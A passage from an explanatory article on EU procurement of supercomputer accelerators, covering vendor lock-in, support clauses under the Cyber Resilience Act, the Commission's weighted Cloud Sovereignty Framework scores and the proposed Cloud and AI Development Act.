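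When sites jointly place one big order for the same accelerator, they all depend on the same vendor. A framework contract with at least two chipmakers, on the same control terms, would keep some competition. Vendors could still refuse the strictest clauses, particularly while they have more orders than they can fill. If all of them refuse, most buyers will accept weaker terms rather than go without a machine.

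Even if an American order forces a vendor to stop support, the contract can require the vendor to give immediate notice where the law allows, apply for any available licence and deliver everything it lawfully can before the order takes effect.

### What EU law adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, makes part of the support clause a legal duty. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 to products that manufacturers place on the EU market. A manufacturer must handle security flaws for a support period that reflects how long customers are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The seller must state at purchase when support ends, and security updates are generally free.

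Most chips in gigafactories that open in 2028 could benefit from the law, depending on when they go on the market. The chips in JUPITER are too old for its main duties to apply. Even for new chips, a buyer should ask for more than the legal minimum. A consortium that installs accelerators at the start of its 18-month preparation period will still need fixes for them six and a half years later. The law also concerns security, so a vendor can comply without repairing a fault that only slows jobs down or writing a driver for a new version of Linux.

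The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, is a scoring method that other buyers can borrow. It rates a cloud service against eight objectives, each on a scale from 0, for no sovereignty, to 4, for full sovereignty. A buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any service that falls below one. It then compares the remaining services by a weighted score:

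| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic sovereignty, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology, including openness | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The minimum levels matter more than the total. A service that scored zero on the supply chain and full marks on everything else would still score 80 per cent overall. The framework was written for cloud services, so a buyer of supercomputers would need to add firmware, spares and the ability to run offline. The buyer could then use the minimum levels to prevent a bidder from making up for poor supply-chain security with 550 more chips.

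The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could eventually make some such requirements common across the EU. The Commission's stated aims for it include at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and providing secure European cloud services for the most critical public uses. The Act isn't law yet, so a buyer signing a contract in early 2027 has to write the protections it needs into that contract.
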